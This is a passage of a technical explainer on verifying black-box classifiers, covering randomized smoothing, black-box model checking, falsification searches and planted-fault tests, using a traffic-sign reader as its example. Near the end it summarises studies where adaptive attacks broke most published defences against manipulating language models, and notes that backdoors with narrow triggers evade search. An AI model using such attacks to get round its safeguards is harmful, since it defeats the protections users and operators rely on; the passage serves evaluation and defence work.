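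DeepAgn's own experiments include a failure of this kind. With the constant set to 0.1, it reported a safe radius that included unsafe changes. With constants of 1 or more, it gave the right answer, but larger constants required more queries. A verifier who does not know the true constant cannot tell whether the reported radius is correct. On one small recurrent network, DeepAgn reported an average safe radius of 0.52. An attack succeeded at an average of 0.84, and POPQORN, a white-box tool, could prove safety only up to 0.02. DeepAgn's figure is plausible and much more useful than POPQORN's, but it depends on an estimated constant.

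GeoRobust, the tool from Wang and colleagues, looks for the worst combination of rotation, shifting and scaling. It treats the possible combinations as a box, queries the centre, and splits the box into thirds. It then keeps splitting the boxes most likely to contain a lower margin, either because the margin at their centre is already low or because they are still large. Every box eventually gets split, so the search converges on the worst combination. After T rounds the remaining error is below

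K × (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where n is the number of quantities that may vary and K is the Lipschitz constant. With rotation, two directions of shift and scaling, n is 4, so halving this limit takes about 16 times as many rounds. And since GeoRobust does not know K, it cannot tell how many rounds are enough.

When GeoRobust stops, it takes the lowest margin it found and subtracts the largest observed slope multiplied by the size of the surrounding box. If the result is positive, it counts the image as verified. The image may still have a violation if the true slope is steeper than the largest observed one, or if the worst combination lies in another box.

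On a CIFAR-10 classifier with rotations of up to 10 degrees, GeoRobust verified 74.8% of images, the same share that survived a dense grid search. This agreement suggests that GeoRobust's estimates were accurate but does not prove it, because the grid could also have missed a narrow dip. TSS, an earlier method that does give a guarantee with a stated confidence, certified 70.6%.

Wang and colleagues also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotation by up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%. The most robust, a large version of the BEiT network, classified 85.6% of images correctly before any change. GeoRobust found no misreading for 65.6% of images and counted 58.2% as verified. For another network, Swin, it found no misreading for 34.6% and counted only 13.2% as verified, so for more than a fifth of the images it neither found a misreading nor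 verified that there was none.

These tools are good at finding violations, including some that random angles would miss. Their positive results are high-confidence but unsound, as SobolBox's developer described his own in 2026. It makes sense for the carmaker to run GeoRobust before asking the supplier for a constant, because a single misread rotation would show that the model violates R2.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

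With a sound Lipschitz constant for changes in colour, one query would be enough to prove something about R4. A photograph with margin M keeps its label under any colour change smaller than M divided by the constant. For large networks, the provable constants are usually too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using the old classifier to build a new one with a known limit on how fast its output can change.

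For each photograph, the wrapper makes many copies and adds random noise to every colour value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. The wrapper sends all the copies to the service and returns the label that comes back most often. It needs only labels from the service, which can be of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee for any base classifier, including one that gives different answers to the same input.

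Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then stays the same for every alteration of the photograph within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. Distance means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If the verifier assumes the worst case, in which one rival has all the remaining probability, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

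The proof identifies the classifier most vulnerable to an attacker. Noisy copies of a photograph form a cloud around it, and altering the photograph moves the whole cloud. Suppose the classifier labels a share p_A of the copies "50". Among all classifiers with the same p_A, that share falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the photograph for a share p_A of the copies to fall on the "50" side. The vote is tied when the photograph reaches the boundary, so "50" keeps its majority under any shorter move, whatever the classifier. Cohen and colleagues also show that a verifier who knows only these probabilities cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier with a flat boundary would fail just beyond this one.

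The verifier does not know p_A exactly, so it estimates a lower limit. Suppose σ is 0.5, the verifier sends 1,000 noisy copies, and the model labels them all "50". With an error probability of 0.001, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23. If only 900 copies agreed, the radius would be about 0.55.

Before drawing these copies, the verifier needs a separate batch to choose which label to count. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies for this. Choosing the most common label and estimating its probability from the same sample would repeat the mistake of choosing a claim after seeing the data, and the label would tend to look more probable than it is.

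Extra copies increase the radius slowly. Even if they all agree, 10,000 copies give a radius of 1.60 and 100,000 give 1.91. Reducing the error probability shrinks the radius only slightly. If the carmaker certifies 1,000 photographs and wants 95% confidence that all the certificates are right, it can divide the 5% error probability equally among them, and the radius for 1,000 agreeing copies falls from 1.23 to 1.17.

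### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the wrapped service. The original service may still misread a slightly altered photograph, and an attacker can exploit this in any car that sends photographs to it directly. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, likewise attributes the certificate to the smoothed classifier. To rely on R4, the carmaker therefore has to run the wrapper in every car for every sign.

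The one advantage of running the wrapper on the road is that the car can certify the photograph it has just taken. If an attacker has altered that photograph by less than the certified radius, the wrapper would have returned the same label for the unaltered one. This takes about 1,100 queries per sign. The label may still be wrong, since a service that always answers "50" gets the largest radius possible for the number of copies used.

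R4 also measures distance differently from the certificate. It limits how far each colour value may move, while the certificate limits the Euclidean distance over all of them. Moving each of d colour values by e gives a Euclidean distance of e√d. For a 32 by 32 colour photograph, a radius of 1.23 covers every alteration that moves each value by up to 5 levels out of 255. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the same radius does not cover every alteration of even one level. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ and recovers some of the loss.

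A sticker on the sign changes the image by more than any such radius. Turning a white patch of 20 by 20 pixels black changes 1,200 colour values from 1 to 0, a Euclidean distance of about 35.

### The cost in accuracy and queries

Noise makes photographs harder to classify, so the wrapped classifier is less accurate than the original. Cohen and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, a standard network that they trained on noisy images. In Pei and colleagues' work, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 76% of ImageNet images correctly.

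| Noise σ | Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

A carmaker could not accept a sign reader that is wrong 43% of the time. Reading speed limits is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, so the loss of accuracy would probably be smaller, but R3 allows only 1 misreading in 1,000. The carmaker would have to test the wrapped service against R3 again, because a result for the original service does not apply to it.

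Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while a vote without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The wrapper declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this by altering a photograph until two labels are nearly tied, even within the certified radius. The car then gets no speed limit instead of a wrong one, and its designers have to decide what it should do. At the 2017 price of $0.001 a query, reading 60 signs an hour with 100 copies each would cost $6 an hour.

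The carmaker also cannot train the supplier's network on noisy photographs, as Cohen and colleagues did with theirs. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead adds a second network that removes most of the noise from each copy before it goes to the service, so the service receives something close to an ordinary photograph. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first provable defence of online vision services. When the noise remover was trained with access to the classifier's internals, the certified accuracy came close to that of Cohen and colleagues. With only black-box access, which is all the carmaker has, the certified accuracy was lower.

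### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to get more out of each query. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightens the statistics for certificates that use the runner-up's probability as well as the winner's. The usual approach divides the allowed error equally among all the labels, which is wasteful when there are 1,000. The paper's method typically divides it among the equivalent of three to five labels, so it certifies more without extra computation. Its ImageNet experiments used 10,000 copies per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues used.

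*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that process both images and text, and works out how much of the radius a verifier loses by using fewer copies. On average, the lower limit on p_A from n copies is roughly

p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

where z is about 3.09 for an error probability of 0.001. If p_A is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, an exact value would give a radius of 0.64. With 1,000 copies the verifier can expect about 0.56, and with 100 copies about 0.43. A verifier with a tight budget can therefore get much of the available radius from a modest sample, as long as the service does not read nearly every copy the same way. When it does, the radius depends heavily on the number of copies.

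The largest reported gains come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10, it reports that 86.1% of images are correct and certified at a distance of 0.5, and 81.0% at 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. Certification was also nearly ten times faster. But the method calculates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network around each image. This probably requires gradients, which would prevent the carmaker from applying it to a service that returns only labels. The certificates also seem to depend on how accurate the approximation is. Between the two distances, the certified share fell by only about five percentage points, compared with about 40 for the earlier method. That would be a remarkable improvement, and an independent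 attack on the certified images would be a good way to check it.

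## Learning a stand-in model and checking it

A verifier who cannot see inside a model can learn a simpler one from its outputs and examine that instead. The verifier has full access to this stand-in model and can prove that it satisfies a property. The proof applies to the original only where the two models agree, so most of the work goes into finding where they differ.

Researchers have developed this method furthest for systems with memory, whose answers depend on earlier inputs as well as the latest one. The sign-reading service treats each photograph separately, so a better example is a hypothetical neural network that controls the door of a driverless shuttle. It receives three signals, "go", "stop" and "press" (a passenger pressing the door button), and after each one it either opens the door or keeps it shut. The property to check is that after a "go", no press opens the door until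 the next "stop".

### The black-box checking loop

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking* (1999), proposed learning a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with a rule for what each input does in each state. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Send sequences of inputs to the system, resetting it before each one, and build a small machine that fits the answers.
2. Run a model checker, a program that searches everything the machine can do, to look for a sequence that violates the property.
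3. If there is one, replay it on the real system. If the system fails too, the violation is real and the search is over. Otherwise the violation is spurious, and the verifier uses it to correct the machine.
4. If the model checker finds no violation, test whether the machine and the system behave alike. Any difference sends the verifier back to step 1.

Suppose the shuttle's network has a flaw, and a second "go" cancels the first. The verifier begins by sending each signal once after a reset, and only "press" opens the door. The simplest machine that fits these answers has one state, in which every press opens the door. The model checker finds that "go, press" would violate the property. On the real shuttle the door stays shut, so the violation is spurious and "go" must lead to a second state. Five more queries show where the other signals lead:

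| State | go | stop | press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Shut, move to B | Shut, stay in A | Open, stay in A |
| B | Shut, move to A | Shut, move to A | Shut, stay in B |

The model checker now finds "go, go, press", and the real door opens when the verifier replays it. The verifier has found a violation using nine different queries. One of the last five was "go, go, press" itself, so checking each answer against the property as it arrived would have caught the flaw slightly earlier.

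### When the stand-in satisfies the property

If the supplier corrects the flaw, the loop produces a two-state machine that satisfies the property, and the verdict then depends on step 4. Peled and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic, that the verifier can reset it and knows all its possible inputs, and that it has at most n states. Under these assumptions, a finite set of tests can determine whether the machine and the system behave identically. For a learned machine with k states and p possible inputs, the standard set contains about k²pⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ queries. This is 12 queries if the verifier knows that the shuttle's network has only two states, and the number triples with each additional state the network might have. A network that opens the door on the tenth press in a row while the shuttle is moving has 11 states, and ruling out such a flaw takes about 236,000 queries.

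No method can avoid this growth in the worst case. Peled and colleagues prove this with "combination lock" machines, which reveal their fault only after one particular sequence of inputs. The proof extends the earlier argument about one bad input among N to sequences of inputs. They point out that such machines are extreme cases, and that a violation turns up much sooner in almost all randomly generated machines. But a backdoor with a secret trigger works like a combination lock, so a verifier looking for one can't count on finding it sooner.

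The verifier also rarely knows a bound on the number of states. In that case, Peled and colleagues suggest running the loop for as long as time allows. If the loop finds no violation, either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest violation exceed a size that depends on how long the loop ran.

### Random tests instead of an exact comparison

Many verifiers test the machine and the system on random sequences instead of comparing them exactly. If the two agree on enough sequences, the verifier accepts the machine as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means the two disagree on at most a fraction ε of sequences drawn in the same way, and "probably" means the verifier accepts a worse machine with probability at most δ.

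Each new machine needs a fresh test, so the verifier has to divide δ among the tests, as PROVERO does. Since nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be, the first can get δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on. The number of sequences in test i is then

nᵢ = (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2) / ε, rounded up.

With an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the first test needs 369 sequences, the second 439 and the third 508.

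The guarantee covers only the distribution that the test sequences came from. Suppose the verifier tests the shuttle with sequences of eleven random signals. Only one sequence in 177,147 consists of a "go" followed by ten presses, so 369 tests have about a 0.2% chance of exposing a door that opens on the tenth press. The PAC claim is still true, because the machine and the network disagree on far fewer than 1% of such sequences. But an impatient passenger is much more likely than a random generator to press the button ten times.

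The stand-in also doesn't strengthen the bound on the violation rate. If the accepted machine satisfies the property, every violation by the real network is a disagreement between the two, so the violation rate is at most 1%. The verifier could have reached the same conclusion, with the same confidence, by testing the network on 299 random sequences and finding no violations, without learning a machine. Learning one is useful because the model checker can use it to generate sequences that random testing would rarely produce.

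Researchers differ in how they report a run that finds no violation. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) describes a version of the procedure that then reports that the system satisfies the property. If the comparison between the learned model and the system used random tests, this is not a sound claim about all of the system's behavior. It would be more accurate to report that the procedure found no evidence of a violation.

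### Stand-ins for neural networks

The shuttle's controller could be a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Mayr, Visca and Yovine applied PAC checking to such networks, and *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the property to guide verification. But a finite-state machine can be a poor match for what a recurrent network has learned. For example, no finite-state machine can check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting, so a finite-state stand-in for a network that does this well would be reliable only up to some depth.

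For image classifiers, the stand-in can be a formula instead of a state machine. DeepPAC, the tool in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021), learns an affine formula (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) that approximates the network near one image. In the simplest version, the verifier runs the classifier on randomly altered copies of the image, then finds the formula A(x) and the smallest width w for which the score margin M(x) lies within w of A(x) on every copy. The lowest value of A is easy to calculate by setting each colour value to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller. If that lowest value is greater than w, the stand-in predicts that no alteration in the region changes the label.

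The prediction can be wrong for copies that the verifier did not sample. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, use a theorem from scenario optimisation, a way of replacing infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them, to limit how often this happens. If the verifier fits m quantities to K random samples, and

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m),

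then with confidence 1 − β at most a fraction ε of all alterations lie outside the band.

For a 32 by 32 colour image, m is 3,074 (3,072 weights, the constant and the width). With ε at 1% and 99.9% confidence, the formula requires about 616,000 queries if the verifier fits every weight at once. Counting misread copies directly would support the same rate claim with 688 queries, provided the classifier misreads none of them. The extra queries give the verifier a stand-in formula that indicates the most dangerous alteration, which it can then try on the real classifier.

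The sample size depends on the number of fitted quantities, not the size of the network, which is consistent with the DeepPAC paper's report that the tool scales well to large networks. But the result is still a rate claim, so it cannot establish R4. DeepPAC also needs scores that the carmaker's service does not return.

### Keeping the parts that the verifier knows

Often the verifier knows how part of a system works. For instance, the shuttle's network may receive its signals from ordinary software whose design is available. *Grey-Box Checking* (Elkind, Genest and colleagues, 2006) keeps such known components as they are and learns only the unknown ones. In model checking, "grey-box" refers to this mix of known and unknown components.

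Their example is a data-collection system with a known interface and two unknown components, a command unit and a sensor. The system must perform a "resume" between a "pause" and a "send". The verifier starts by assuming that the unknown components can take any of their actions at any time. The model checker then finds a possible violation, "error, pause, data, send". A test shows that the sensor never reports an error as its first action, so this sequence cannot happen. The verifier corrects its model of the sensor and leaves the interface unchanged.

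Testing an unknown component separately can take far fewer tests than treating it and a known component as one black box. If the unknown component has n states, the known component has m states and there are p possible inputs, the number of tests grows in the worst case like n²pⁿ when the verifier can test the unknown component separately, and like (mn)²pᵐⁿ when the two are treated as one. With three unknown states, ten known states and four possible inputs, the first formula gives 576 and the second about 10²¹.

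Knowing one component saves fewer tests when the verifier can test only the assembled system, because that component may block the inputs that would reveal most about the unknown one. Elkind and colleagues prove that the number of tests may then have to grow exponentially with the number of possible inputs. The verifier still needs far fewer tests than one who ignores the known component.

### How quickly the loop finds violations

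Most users of these methods learn the whole machine first and run the model checker only at the end. Peled and colleagues had proposed checking every intermediate machine, but nobody had measured the benefit systematically until Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on 77 systems in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025). In December 2025, they reported that checking every intermediate machine took 3.4% of the queries needed when learning the whole machine first. The updated version, *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (2026), puts the figure at 3%.

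The systems were Bluetooth devices, programs that implement the security protocols SSH and DTLS, and 30 industrial controllers derived from software by ASML, a maker of chip-production machines. All were conventional software, not neural networks. The researchers ran the tests on state machines that earlier studies had learned from these systems, because they estimated that testing the real systems would have taken decades. Learning a state machine for one real SSH server had taken two days.

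The systems had 310 known property violations in total. The loop found 304 of them in at least one of 50 runs, and 278 in an average run. For the ASML controllers, the paper reports a success rate of 96%, which matches the share found in at least one run. The loop found all the violations in the other systems every time, so an average run must have found about 150 of the controllers' 182 violations, or 82%. A verifier who runs the loop once on these controllers should expect a rate closer to 82%.

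The 3% figure comes from 118 violations in systems simple enough to learn completely. The loop found them after 4,047 queries on average, compared with 251,733 for learning the whole machine first. A rough machine was often enough to find a violation. One controller had 3,966 states, but learned machines averaging 14 states exposed all five of its violations.

These savings largely disappear when there is no violation to find. On 43 systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, the loop took an average of 120,833 queries to finish, compared with 121,945 for learning the whole machine. Both totals leave out the hardest part of a real verification. The researchers knew the true machines and stopped as soon as the learned one matched, but a verifier with only black-box access would have to keep testing without knowing whether a difference remained.

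Pellen and colleagues also compared the loop with model-based testing, which generated tests from the property without learning a machine. Model-based testing found 32 of 48 violations using ten times as many tests as the loop had needed queries, while the loop found all 48. The comparison favours the loop somewhat, because the researchers chose violations it had already found with low to moderate effort.

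On physical systems, step 4 tends to take most of the time because every test requires running the system or a slow simulation. Shijubo and colleagues need fewer of these tests because they check the stand-in against a stricter version of the original property, such as "p and q" instead of "p or q". The stricter property produces more suspected violations, and each spurious one improves the stand-in without a round of random tests. On a simulated automatic gearbox, this made the loop up to 66% faster.

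### Where the method fits

Black-box checking works best on systems with few states, few inputs and a reliable reset, such as controllers and network protocols. For a protocol, engineers write an adapter that turns an abstract input such as "open a connection" into the exact message the system expects. The learner then handles perhaps 20 inputs instead of every possible message. The systems in Pellen and colleagues' study had up to 200 inputs.

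A large language model fails most of these conditions. It may have 100,000 possible tokens, which makes ten billion two-token sequences. Its next answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so two conversations seldom leave it in the same state, and a learner would never finish telling those states apart. An adapter could group prompts into a few types, such as "asks for a password", but the model may refuse one wording and comply with another. The stand-in would then describe only how the model responds to the wordings the adapter used.

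Language models also often answer the same prompt differently, while the ordinary loop requires a deterministic system. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023), in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*, remove that restriction by learning a machine whose moves have probabilities. Their tool looks for the input strategy most likely to produce a chosen outcome, such as a communication error, then runs it repeatedly on the real system to check the predicted probability. This method handles random answers but not large numbers of inputs or states. Pellen and colleagues list systems with many inputs, and richer machines that can handle data and nondeterminism, among the field's main challenges. They suggest that, in the meantime, language models can help write adapters and extract properties from the documents that define a protocol.

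## Searching for violations and reading a failed search

A verifier can search for violations on the real system, without a stand-in model. In this method, called falsification, the verifier uses each answer from the system to help choose the next input. Falsification suits R4, the requirement that no alteration within a stated pixel distance changes the label, because one confirmed violation shows that the system fails the requirement. A search that finds no violation is much harder to interpret.

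### The search loop

A directed search needs a score that shows how close each output came to a violation. For the sign-reading service this can be the score margin M, which is negative when the service misreads the photograph. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat falsification as the task of making such a score as low as possible. The search then runs in a loop:

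1. Run the model on a few starting inputs and score the results.
2. Use the scores to propose new inputs.
3. Run the new inputs. If one violates the property, save it, run it again to confirm, and stop.
4. Otherwise return to step 2, until the query budget runs out or a stopping rule applies, such as no improvement in the last 1,000 queries.

Search methods differ mainly in step 2. Random search ignores the scores and draws each input independently. It cannot get stuck in a local minimum, but if one input in a million is a violation, it needs about a million queries on average to find one. Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs, combines those with the lowest scores and makes small random changes to the results.

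Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then queries inputs where that model predicts a low score or is very uncertain. This takes extra computation per query, which is worthwhile when each query is a slow simulation. The method works poorly when thousands of colour values can vary at once. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses Bayesian search to estimate how often a system fails, and finds individual failures in the process.

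Tree search builds an input from a series of choices, such as which pixel to change next. At each step it takes the option with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the option's average reward so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached this step, and c is a constant. The second term is large for neglected options, so the search keeps returning to them.

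### Changing a few pixels of a traffic light

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) applies tree search to image classifiers. A standard image-processing program, which uses no information about the network, first picks out the features of an image that a person is likely to notice. The search then chooses a feature and a pixel near it, and sets that pixel to its highest or lowest value. It repeats this until the label changes or the alteration becomes too large. Smaller alterations earn a larger reward, so the search needs only labels from the network.

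One of the networks had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard photographs. The search changed the network's label for 1,000 photographs by altering an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 colour values in each, which took about 0.3 seconds per photograph. It also changed the label to "green" for all of the roughly 500 photographs not already labelled green, altering an average of 3.23 values, or about one pixel, in each.

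The search did not always find the smallest alteration. On handwritten digits, with a minute per image, it changed an average of 14.1 values, while a white-box attack needed only 8.5. A verifier who relied on the search alone would have overestimated the network's robustness.

These violations would not refute R4, either, because changing a pixel from dark to light would normally exceed the pixel distance that R4 allows. The search has to stay within the inputs that the property covers.

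Wicker and colleagues prove that a failed search guarantees safety if it tries every combination on a fine enough grid and the network has a known Lipschitz constant. They estimate roughly 1,000²⁰ combinations for small images, so no real search comes close to trying them all. In practice, they stop the search after, for example, 20 rounds in a row without improvement, which saves time but does not guarantee safety.

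### Near-collisions between aircraft

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They had the prototype only as a compiled program, which they ran inside a flight simulator.

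The search controlled the simulator's random numbers, which determined the pilots' manoeuvres. It received a fixed reward for a near-collision. If none occurred, it received a penalty proportional to the smallest distance between the aircraft. Its score also included the logarithm of each manoeuvre's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so more plausible failures scored higher.

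The choice of distance matters because some scores don't change when a gap narrows. A common score for this property is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100 at each moment, where h and v are the horizontal and vertical gaps in feet. If h stays at 3,000 while v falls from 150 to 110, the score stays at 2,500. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft, which falls when either gap narrows.

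The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 simulations for each. In a separate comparison, random simulation found none in the same computing time. Some of the 18 were far-fetched, such as those in which pilots first steered hard against the system's advice. In a further test with three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. In some of these, the system directed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate, a flaw that the developers already knew about and were working on.

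The search found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) likewise describes stress testing as able to find weaknesses but unable to guarantee performance. Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars and language models.

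### When the score gives no direction

The carmaker's service returns only labels, so the search cannot follow M. The verifier can still guide the search somewhat by starting from large alterations that the service misreads and looking for smaller ones that it also misreads, using the size of the alteration as the score. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) recommends a random version of this search as a check on other attacks. But the verifier learns from each answer only whether one alteration worked, so the search usually needs many more queries than it would with M.

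A search guided by scores can also fail if the scores stay flat until it reaches a violation. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of file formats that begin with a "magic number". A program rejects any file without it and never runs the code that may contain a fault. Suppose the number is four bytes long. If the program reported how many bytes were right so far, a search could find all four in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If it reported only "invalid file", the search would need about 2.1 billion tries on average.

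A backdoor in a neural network can behave in the same way, with M staying high until the whole trigger is present. The supplier can also flatten the score by accident, for example by rounding the service's scores to whole percentages. All the violations remain, but most small alterations then leave M unchanged, so M can't guide the search towards them.

### What 100,000 failed queries mean for R4

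Suppose a search finds an altered photograph of a 50 sign that the service reads as 80. The verifier checks that the service reads the original correctly, that every colour value in the altered photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255 and within the stated distance of the original, and that the service makes the same mistake when it receives the saved file again. If all these checks pass, R4 is false for this version of the service, however many other photographs it reads correctly.

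Suppose the search makes 100,000 queries and finds no violation. Estimating how M responds to each colour value of a 32 by 32 photograph takes 3,073 queries, so 100,000 queries allow about 32 downhill steps on one photograph, or about a third of a step on each of 100 photographs. Estimating the slope with fewer queries would let the search take more steps, but it would still try almost none of the alterations that R4 covers. A service that violates R4 on one of the untried alterations could have given the same 100,000 answers.

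The verifier can report only that this search, with this access and budget, found no violation on these photographs. That is still useful, because an attacker with the same methods and a similar budget would probably fail too, though one with better methods might succeed.

### Why the sampling formulas do not apply

The formula for random samples does not apply to the 100,000 failed queries, because it requires independent draws from the distribution in the claim. A search chooses each input based on earlier answers, and may make all its queries in one small region. The failed queries therefore don't justify the bound the formula would give, which is a violation rate of at most about 1 in 33,000 with 95% confidence.

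The error can also be large in the other direction. Lee and colleagues' search found a near-collision from 18% of its starting positions. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017% of almost six million random encounters from the same traffic model. The first figure is roughly a thousand times the second because it counts the starts from which some sequence of manoeuvres, however unlikely, led to a near-collision.

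Biased samples can support an estimate if the verifier knows the bias. In importance sampling, the verifier draws inputs from a distribution q that produces more failures than the real one, p, and counts each violation x as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For instance, snow might appear in 2% of real photographs and half of the test photographs. Each misreading in snow then counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others as 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 10,000 test photographs include 50 misreadings in snow and one elsewhere, the estimated rate is

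(50 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 10,000,

or about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 196 without the weights. This works only if q is known and gives every possible violation some chance of appearing. A search that changes its aim after every answer, or never visits part of the input space, meets neither condition.

Böhme proposes a different estimate for fuzzing, borrowed from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to see. If n inputs have produced f behaviours that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about f/n. With 20 such behaviours after 100,000 inputs, that chance is about 1 in 5,000. If no input has exposed a fault so far, this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will.

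The estimate helps the verifier decide whether to continue the same search, but it gives no upper limit on what a different search would find. It also assumes that the method of choosing inputs stays roughly the same. *STADS* (2018), which tested this approach, found that the bias from choosing inputs adaptively was large at the start of a fuzzing campaign and shrank as discoveries slowed.

### Planting faults to test the search

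A verifier can test a search by running it on a model known to contain a violation. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) slightly modified neural networks so that every test image was certain to have a violation nearby. An attack that failed on the modified network was too weak to support any claim about the original. Of 13 published defences, 11 had original evaluations that failed this test. Stronger attacks that did break those defences passed it.

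The carmaker cannot modify the supplier's network, but it can put a small program between the search and the service. The program plants faults by returning a wrong label for certain altered photographs within R4's distance, and it passes everything else through. Someone other than the searchers should choose these photographs. If the search finds all of 59 planted faults, the carmaker can use the rule for a sample with no violations to claim with 95% confidence that the search finds at least 95% of faults of that kind.

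The qualifier "of that kind" matters because a planted fault that covers a wide region, or lowers the score all around it, is easier to find than a backdoor with a narrow trigger. The carmaker should therefore plant faults of several sizes and report the search's success rate for each.

Running two unrelated searches provides another check. If a plain random search finds a violation that the directed search missed, something is wrong with the directed search. If both find violations, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many they missed. Suppose one search finds violations on 30 photographs and the other on 24, with 18 photographs in common. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all the photographs with violations, its 24 suggest a total of about 40. The two searches together found 36, so they missed about four. This estimate is probably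 too low, since both searches tend to find the easy violations. If neither search finds anything, the method gives no estimate.

### Searchers who know the defence

Many published evaluations have used searches that were too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the tests had used either fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues adapted their search to each defence and used far more computing time. Their attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of the 12. Against two of the defences, a fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

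These results show that the defences can fail, but not how hard they are to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing. They cite a long-standing rule in security that an evaluator should assume the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Human attackers were also effective, succeeding in every scenario of an online contest with more than 500 participants, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

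*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on newer models, and its results rose and fell across versions. The carmaker should therefore tell its searchers everything it knows about the service's defences and repeat the search after each update.

### Budgets and penetration tests

A report of a failed search should state the number of queries per photograph and in total, the methods, the hours of human work, what the searchers knew, and whether they saw scores or only labels. It should also show how the number of violations found, including planted ones, grew as the search effort increased. Lee and colleagues' search kept finding more near-collisions as its computing time increased, which suggests that a longer run would have found others.

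A failed search with few attempts needs particularly careful interpretation. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker failed in all 12 attempts to make a protected system authorise an action. Even if these had been independent random trials, which they were not, 12 failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. The paper's stronger evidence is a separate exhaustive check of the rule that governs authorisation.

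Penetration testers similarly promise only to try to break into a client's system within an agreed scope and time, and to report what they find. They don't guarantee that the system has no other weaknesses, though a client used to proofs may read a clean report as a pass.

Certification can blur this distinction. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer was part of the security certification of medical devices. The scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, and individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. The carmaker can avoid this by fixing the budget in the contract and setting a minimum share of planted faults that the searchers must find before a clean result counts as evidence.

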